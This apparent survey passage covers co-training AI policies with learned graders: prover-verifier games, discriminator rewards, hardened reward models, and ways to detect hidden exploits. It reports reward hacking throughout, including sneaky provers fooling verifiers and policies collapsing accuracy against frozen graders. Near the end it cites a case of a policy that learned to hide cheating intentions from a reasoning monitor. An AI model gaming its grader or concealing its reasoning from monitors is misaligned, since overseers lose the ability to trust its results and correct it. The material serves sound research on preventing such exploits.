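Kirchner and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. One model played both provers, and a prompt set its role. In each round, they first trained the verifier on equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, drawn from the original model and the provers of all previous rounds. They then fixed the verifier and trained the prover for thousands of steps. Both models restarted from their original weights every round, so only the verifier's training data carried over.

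This verifier moves first in each round, but it isn't a true Stackelberg leader because it trains on past attacks and its training doesn't account for the next one. The method works to the extent that new attacks resemble old ones.

The verifier became harder to fool, as the sneaky prover needed more steps with each round to find convincing wrong solutions. After the initial round, none of the separate attackers trained with three different rewards broke a verifier with 1% of the prover's pretraining compute within 8,000 steps. Two of the three could still exploit a verifier with 0.1% until round 4.

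When the verifier had 0.01% of the prover's compute, training was unstable and the provers were weak. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they couldn't rule out poor settings as the cause.

They also tested whether people found the solutions easier to check. In the main study, 75 contractors made about 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds for each solution. Training the prover only for correct answers made its solutions long and eventually unintelligible, and the contractors became slower and less accurate. When the prover was trained with the verifier, the contractors' accuracy and speed improved over the rounds and ended about where they were for the original model, while the prover solved many more problems than that model. It still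 solved only roughly 60% of problems, against 80% for the prover trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

#### Rewards that let the verifier take a shortcut

The reward that worked best gave a flat penalty to any solution with a below-average verifier score, even if the solution fitted the prover's role. A second reward followed the theory more closely by putting the role first, but it worked worse. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky provers kept distinct styles that a very small classifier could tell apart throughout training. The verifier could then learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of learning to check the mathematics. When the source of a response predicts its label, a label-trained grader can become close to a reference-trained one.

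A third experiment dropped the roles and trained the prover on the verifier's score alone, as in ordinary co-training. Each round continued until fewer than 20% of solutions were correct, and those solutions were then added to the verifier's data. Over-optimisation generally took longer to appear in later rounds. Verifiers with between 0.3% and 1% of the prover's compute benefited most. Up to 1%, larger verifiers needed fewer rounds before the prover failed to break them within 8,000 steps. This suggests that repeated retraining can use up the exploits a policy can find, if the grader has enough capacity. A pilot study found no sign that these solutions became easier for people to check, but it had only ten contractors, who saw the rounds in order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

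#### Separating solving from explaining

Kirchner and colleagues suggested that a second model could rewrite solutions for checking. Kim and Lee (2026) built such a system in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. They trained a solver only for correctness, froze it, and then trained a translator to turn its solutions into a form the verifier can check. A faithful translator must keep the solver's answer, while a sneaky one argues for a wrong answer. They proved that the verifier-leading equilibria are exactly those in which the translator is faithful and the verifier accepts its correct solutions and rejects every incorrect one, so the verifier should reject the translation when the solver is wrong.

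Kim and Lee used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for the solver and translator, and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model for the verifier. Of 1,024 test problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. The prover in an ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3% right. It had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee say may explain part of the gap. They reported only two rounds in detail and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check, so the experiment shows that translation preserved accuracy but not that it improved legibility.

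### Setting the speeds

Which model should move first depends on which will adapt last. When the policy leads, it no longer benefits from exploits that the next retraining of the grader would catch, but only as long as developers keep retraining the grader. When the grader leads, it has to withstand a policy that has plenty of time to search for its weaknesses. Developers need a grader that can do this if they plan to freeze it and use it to train other policies or to check outputs in deployment.

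Most co-training systems never name a leader. They choose learning rates and numbers of updates, which together set a rough speed ratio:

$$\tau\approx\frac{n_{\text{grader}}\;\eta_{\text{grader}}}{n_{\text{policy}}\;\eta_{\text{policy}}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of updates in each round of the loop and $\eta$ is the learning rate. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) uses language models as both leader and follower and sets the ratio to 2.5, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ for the follower and $8\times10^{-6}$ for the leader. Such numbers don't transfer easily between systems, because multiplying a grader's loss by ten has the same effect as a tenfold learning rate under plain gradient descent, and lowering $\beta$ makes the policy move further for the same scores. Damani and colleagues update the discriminator only when its accuracy falls below 80%, so their ratio varies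 during training.

How often the grader is retrained matters even when the average ratio stays the same. Alternating a thousand policy steps with a thousand grader steps gives the same $\tau$ as alternating single steps, but the policy then trains against a fixed grader for a thousand steps and can exploit it. A grader that gets new human labels once a month also can't keep up with a policy that changes every hour, whatever the grader's learning rate.

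The convergence theorems apply only near an equilibrium, so it matters where the warm-up leaves the policy and the grader. Training the grader alone at first brings it close to its best response to the initial policy. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* instead starts both players at the same learning rate and gradually raises the ratio of the follower's rate to the leader's to 2.5 over the warm-up.

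The two freeze tests for a Nash equilibrium also show which model is in effect leading. If refitting a copy of the grader just before a policy update barely lowers its loss, the grader has already adapted to the policy, and the policy is leading. If training a copy of the policy further just before a grader update barely raises its score, the policy has already adapted fully to the grader, and the grader is leading.

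## If training settles, does the policy do what people wanted?

Training can settle on a policy that doesn't do what people wanted. In the exploit game with an honest answer worth 0.4, the policy always cheats at equilibrium. How good the equilibrium is depends mainly on where the grader's labels come from.

### The limit of copying a reference

At a GAN's ideal equilibrium, the generator reproduces the data distribution and the discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. This is a strong guarantee for photographs, because the goal is to make more samples like the data, and nobody has to define a good photograph. With a grader trained on references, the equivalent is a policy that writes exactly like the references.

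The grader's signal fades as the policy gets close to that point. Suppose a reference writer solves a problem correctly 60% of the time and the policy does so with probability $s$. The ideal grader scores a correct answer above a wrong one by

$$\log\frac{0.6\,(1-s)}{0.4\,s}$$

| Policy's accuracy $s$ | 20% | 40% | 55% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of a correct answer over a wrong one | 1.79 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.98 | −2.54 |

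A grader would need about 800 responses to this prompt from each side to tell a lead of 0.20 from zero by two standard errors, and developers often have only one reference per prompt. A neural network can pool evidence from similar prompts, but when the policy is close to the reference, much of the difference between scores is still noise. The usual policy update then divides the scores by their spread, which makes the noise as large as a real signal would be. Current policies may not get that close to the reference. In the runs by Ma and colleagues, the grader still picked out the teacher's response about 90% of the time.

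The right side of the table shows the more serious problem. Once the policy is more accurate than its references, the grader scores wrong answers above correct ones, and training pushes accuracy back down to 60%. A better grader doesn't help, because the labels depend on who wrote a response, not on whether it is right. It would hold accuracy to 60% more strictly. A grader that can't check the mathematics neither rewards nor penalizes correctness.

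*TAD* (2026) trains robot controllers on a teacher's recorded behaviour. Its reward is the discriminator's log-odds, which is positive only when $D$ is above 1/2. A movement that does the job better than the teacher's would still earn a negative reward if it looked different. The paper describes the reward as "learned teacher-likeness, not ground-truth task success". In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, the largest student trained with the paper's method, GAD, slightly outscored its teacher. However, the judge rated general quality, and the student did not yet write like the teacher.

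The score also can't serve as a general measure of quality after training. *GLARE* (2026), which forecasts social dynamics, trains its discriminator to pick out a real response from a set that also contains several from the policy. The ideal score is again $\log(p/\pi)$ plus a constant, so it changes whenever the policy does, and *GLARE* warns against treating it as a "calibrated, policy-independent measure of response quality". Wiliński and colleagues also use their discriminator without further training, sampling several responses and returning the one with the highest score. That works for the policy on which they fitted the discriminator. But if a policy matched its references perfectly, an up-to-date discriminator would score all the candidates equally, and the choice would be random.

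### What replaces the guarantee for a label-trained grader

A grader trained on labels does not have this ceiling. If judges can tell a good answer from a better one, the grader can keep scoring the better one higher even after the policy writes better than every reference writer. But the equilibrium no longer guarantees that the policy matches anything outside the training loop.

A weaker guarantee follows from the policy's best response. Let $U$ be the true quality of a response, measured on the same scale as the score $r$, and write $U(\pi)$ for a policy's average quality. Leave out the KL penalty. If $\hat\pi$ gets the highest average score of all policies, then for any other policy $\pi'$

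$$U(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;U(\pi')\;-\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\,r-U\,]}_{\text{overrating of } \hat\pi}\;-\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[\,U-r\,]}_{\text{underrating of } \pi'}$$

So the policy is nearly as good as the best alternative if the grader doesn't overrate the policy's outputs or underrate the alternative's.

Co-training reduces overrating because judges keep labelling the policy's latest responses, but it does little about underrating because judges never see responses the policy doesn't write. Suppose the policy can give a detailed answer of quality 0.6, which the grader scores correctly, or a brief one of quality 0.8, which the grader scores at 0.4 because of an accident in early training. The reference model gives each answer half the time. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy still writes the brief answer 12% of the time. Judges label those answers, the grader raises their score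 to 0.8, and the policy moves to 88% brief answers. With $\beta=0.01$, the brief answer turns up about once in 500 million samples, so in practice the mistake is permanent. The policy and grader are stable, and the grader is accurate on every response in its data. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.

Collecting more labels doesn't help if judges consistently overrate some kind of response, because the grader learns their mistake and the policy converges on it. A co-trained system therefore needs some source of truth that the policy can't change. The three systems below each had a different one.

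### Adding human comparisons to a reference-trained grader

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) is an early system that used both kinds of label. Its grader trained on two sets of pairs. In one, the better response was a "golden" answer from GPT-4 and the worse one came from the current policy. The other contained human comparisons for the same 20,000 queries, taken from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. The grader minimised

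$$L=L_{\text{golden}}+\beta_2\,L_{\text{human}}$$

where each term is a Bradley–Terry loss and $\beta_2$ sets the weight of the human pairs.

The human pairs raise the imitation ceiling, and in the 60% example it is possible to work out by how much. Suppose judges prefer a correct answer to a wrong one nine times out of ten. Let $w$ be $\beta_2$ times the share of human pairs that compare a correct answer with a wrong one. The grader scores the two kinds of answer equally when its training data contain as many wins as losses for the correct one:

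$$0.6(1-s)+0.9w=0.4s+0.1w\quad\Rightarrow\quad s=0.6+0.8w$$

Without human pairs, the policy stops at 60% accuracy. With $w=0.25$ it stops at 80%, and at $w=0.5$ and above the source labels no longer limit its accuracy.

The experiments started from two 7-billion-parameter models already trained to follow instructions. The policy wrote four responses to each of 66,000 other queries, the grader scored them, and one of three existing methods, including DPO, trained the policy on the scored responses. The baseline used the same procedure with a grader trained only on the human pairs.

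Adding the golden pairs raised the grader's accuracy on new human comparisons from 63.0% to about 67%, and two more rounds of co-training brought it to 67.6%. With DPO, the stronger policy's win rate against its starting model rose from 68.9% to 74.2%. Its loss rate stayed at 14.9%, so the extra wins came from ties. Most of the grader's improvement came in the first round, which suggests that the golden answers mattered more than the repeated co-training.

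When the researchers removed the human pairs and trained the grader only on references, its accuracy on human comparisons fell to 56.6%, where guessing would give 50%. They judged it too poor to train a policy. A grader can be good at recognising GPT-4's writing and still predict human preferences poorly.

The researchers normally retrained the grader from its original weights in each round. When they instead continued from the previous round's grader, the policy did best of all in the second round but failed to improve properly in the third, while the grader's predicted probabilities drifted further from the judges' choices. The grader may have overfitted to the recent policy.

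The paper does not directly test for exploits. Its automatic scores came from reward models trained on the same human dataset, so any bias in that dataset, such as one towards longer answers, could raise both the policy's score and the final evaluation.

### Learning from a checker

Cooper uses a rule-based checker as its ground truth, comparing a response's final answer with the known solution. Hong and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter grader on 58,700 solutions from 11 language models, keeping only those on which the checker and another language model agreed. They then trained two small policies on 10,000 math problems, with 16 responses per problem. The table gives accuracy on school problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH500).

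| Reward | Qwen 1.5B, GSM8K | Qwen 1.5B, MATH500 | Llama 1B, GSM8K | Llama 1B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74.1% | 54.6% | 50.4% | 29.6% |
| Checker only | 76.4% | 57.6% | 56.6% | 34.2% |
| Frozen grader | 30.8% | 29.7% | 36.3% | 20.7% |
| Co-trained grader | 77.0% | 58.1% | 57.1% | 34.9% |

The policy learned to exploit the frozen grader. At around step 120 of the Qwen run, its average reward jumped to nearly 1.0 while its accuracy on MATH500 dropped from 58% to below 52% and kept falling. With the co-trained grader, the average reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy rose throughout. Updating the grader either prevented the exploit or stopped it before it could spread.

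It is fairer to compare Cooper with the checker alone, which also avoided the collapse. Cooper scored only about half a point higher on average over five tests, for both models. A gap that small needs several repeated runs before anyone relies on it. A learned grader can accept correct answers in unusual formats, many of which the checker wrongly rejects. But in these experiments, the main benefit of co-training was preventing the collapse, and it improved very little on the checker that supplied the grader's labels.

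Hong and colleagues also tracked the grader's accuracy on a fixed benchmark of solutions during training. It stayed near 89.7%, which they take as evidence that co-training kept the grader stable. This is weak evidence that the grader had no exploits, because the frozen grader scored 89.4% on the same benchmark and the policy still exploited it. The benchmark contains other models' solutions, so it can miss exploits that appear in the policy's own. Measuring the grader's errors on the policy's wrong answers would be a better test, since those answers never enter Cooper's training pairs.

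### A discriminator alongside fixed rewards

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a model to play chords along with a live musician. The model has to choose each chord before it hears the next melody note. They first trained it on songs with supervised learning, then used reinforcement learning to reward chords that a group of frozen graders scored as fitting the melody. The policy learned to exploit the graders by repeating a few simple chords that fit almost any melody.

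To stop this, Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learned to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs. The policy's total reward was the sum of the frozen graders' score, the discriminator's reward $-\log(1-D)$, and hand-written penalties for long silences, stopping early, invalid output and playing the same chord more than four times in a row.

For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator updated once every five policy updates. After that, it updated only when its reward to the policy, averaged over the last three updates, exceeded 1.0. At the GAN equilibrium, $D=1/2$ and the reward is $\log2\approx0.69$. A reward of 1.0 corresponds to $D\approx0.63$, so the discriminator stayed frozen until the policy was clearly fooling it. The policy could exploit the frozen discriminator, but only until the average reward passed the threshold. Over 1,000 policy updates,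 the discriminator updated 67 times, 27 of them after the first 200 policy updates.

The researchers measured harmony by the share of time the melody note belongs to the current chord, and diversity by a score that roughly counts the distinct chord patterns in a set.

| Training | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
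| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Chords from the real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Adding the discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. The gain in diversity was consistent across three random seeds, but the gain in harmony was about as large as the variation between seeds. In a blind trial, 12 experienced musicians rated the new model above an earlier system without a discriminator for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. One complained that the earlier system kept repeating the same two chords.

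The discriminator's input is the chords without the melody. The imitation ceiling therefore applies only to how natural the chords sound, and the policy doesn't lose reward for fitting a melody better than the human accompaniments do. Damani and colleagues similarly used a checker for correctness and a discriminator for style.

The source of truth here has three parts: the corpus of songs, the frozen graders and the hand-written rules. When Wu and colleagues removed the rules, the policy learned to write invalid sequences that no instrument could play as chords, and these scored well on the remaining rewards. No real song contains such a sequence, so an ideal discriminator would have rejected them, but the actual one, which was updated only a few times, didn't. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's signal in the full system lowered harmony to 0.456 and left diversity about the same.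 The discriminator did stop the exploit it was designed for, but a simple rule was more reliable against the invalid sequences.

### Hardening the grader before training

Developers can instead look for a grader's weaknesses before any policy trains against it, and then freeze the grader. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) attacked graders by taking responses that people had rejected and editing them until they scored higher than the preferred ones. They also inserted random sentences into good responses to see whether the score went up.

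To harden a grader, they edited its training examples in similar ways and penalised it whenever the edited text scored above the original. They also trained it with small, deliberately harmful changes to the numerical representations of its input. The table shows how often each attack, using up to 512 editing steps, succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter grader.

| Attack | Ordinary grader | Hardened grader |
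|---|---|---|
| Inserting, deleting or swapping characters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Swapping tokens, guided by the grader's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Swapping in plausible words from another model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | 0.03% |

Most attacks still succeeded, but they took longer. The character and word edits needed 276 steps on average against the hardened grader, up from 98. The grader's ability to predict human preferences hardly changed.

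The researchers then froze both graders and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy against each. A separate language model preferred the policy from the hardened grader in 46.3% of comparisons and the other policy in 42.6%, with the rest tied. A stronger KL penalty widened the gap to 46.1% against 39.9%. The policy from the hardened grader also stayed closer to its starting point. Both results are consistent with it finding fewer exploits, but the improvement is modest, and the experiment didn't identify which exploits it avoided.

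A hardened grader is a fixed target, so it can't cycle with the policy. It also has no imitation ceiling, and developers can reuse it for other policies. But they have to guess the attacks in advance, and training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. For example, making the grader robust to small numerical changes didn't measurably improve its resistance to inserted sentences. A policy in training also doesn't edit text one token at a time, so an attack's success rate is only a rough guide to what the policy will find. In co-training, developers don't have to guess the exploits because the policy itself supplies them. The verifier-led games lie between the two, because each verifier trains on the attacks of earlier provers and then stays fixed.

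### Settling on a hidden exploit

Co-training can also settle at a point where the policy exploits the grader and nothing in the loop corrects it. In their April 2026 survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its grader can converge on an "obfuscated equilibrium of reward hacking" if they adapt only to each other. The policy still games the score, but in a way that no longer shows up in the grader's training data.

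Suppose the exploit game has a third exploit, C, which is worthless but which the judges mistake for an excellent answer. The grader learns to score C at 1, and its loss doesn't rise, because this score agrees with its labels. The grader never patches C, so the policy soon uses it every time. If the policy had been switching between A and B as the grader patched each in turn, it now stops. The score is high and steady, and the grader's loss is low. The pair passes both freeze tests, because neither model can improve while the other is fixed. So when training suddenly settles, the policy may have found an answer that people want, or a bad answer that they mistake for a good one.

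In their survey, Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker's group as evidence that this can happen with a monitor. In coding tasks, a second model that read a policy's written reasoning could often detect cheating. When training began to reward the policy for passing the monitor, the policy learned to leave its intentions out of the reasoning and kept cheating. Wang and colleagues also cite work in which a model that generated its own reward signal often failed to become a reliable judge, and they conclude from this that such loops need outside human preference data.

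What would detect a hidden exploit is the gap between the grader's score and an independent measure of quality, both taken on the policy's current responses. The survey defines this gap for a single response as

$$\Delta(x,y)=r^\star(x,y)-\tilde r(x,y)$$

where $r^\star$ is what people actually want and $\tilde r$ is the score. Nobody can observe $r^\star$ in full, but developers can estimate it with careful experts, hidden tests or a stronger checker, on a sample of prompts. If the score holds steady or rises between checkpoints while the independent measure falls, the policy is exploiting the grader. In Cooper's comparison, accuracy on test problems played this role, and it is what exposed the frozen grader.

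For a pass/fail measure, a sample of 400 responses gives a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to make a ten-point drop between checkpoints easy to see. Checking the highest-scoring responses separately also helps, because an exploit that appears in only 2% of outputs will hardly change the average. The measure has to stay out of training and checkpoint selection, because repeatedly using it for either selects for policies that fool it too.

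Signals that are easier to collect are less reliable. The KL divergence from the reference model measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction, and a policy can become more flattering with very little increase in KL. The survey describes a more useful automatic test, Evaluator Stress Tests, which changes the formatting in one set of copies of the policy's responses and damages the content in another. If the score reacts more to the formatting than to the content, the grader is rewarding presentation. The test needs no human labels, but it only finds the kinds of exploits that its edits imitate.

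These checks on the policy's own responses would not reveal a self-confirming equilibrium, because the grader's mistake is about responses the policy has stopped writing. To find it, developers have to collect answers from elsewhere, such as the original model, other models or human writers, and ask judges to compare them with the policy's. If judges often prefer an answer that the grader scores lower, the policy has probably settled too early, and adding those comparisons to the grader's training data lets further training move the policy toward the answers judges prefer.
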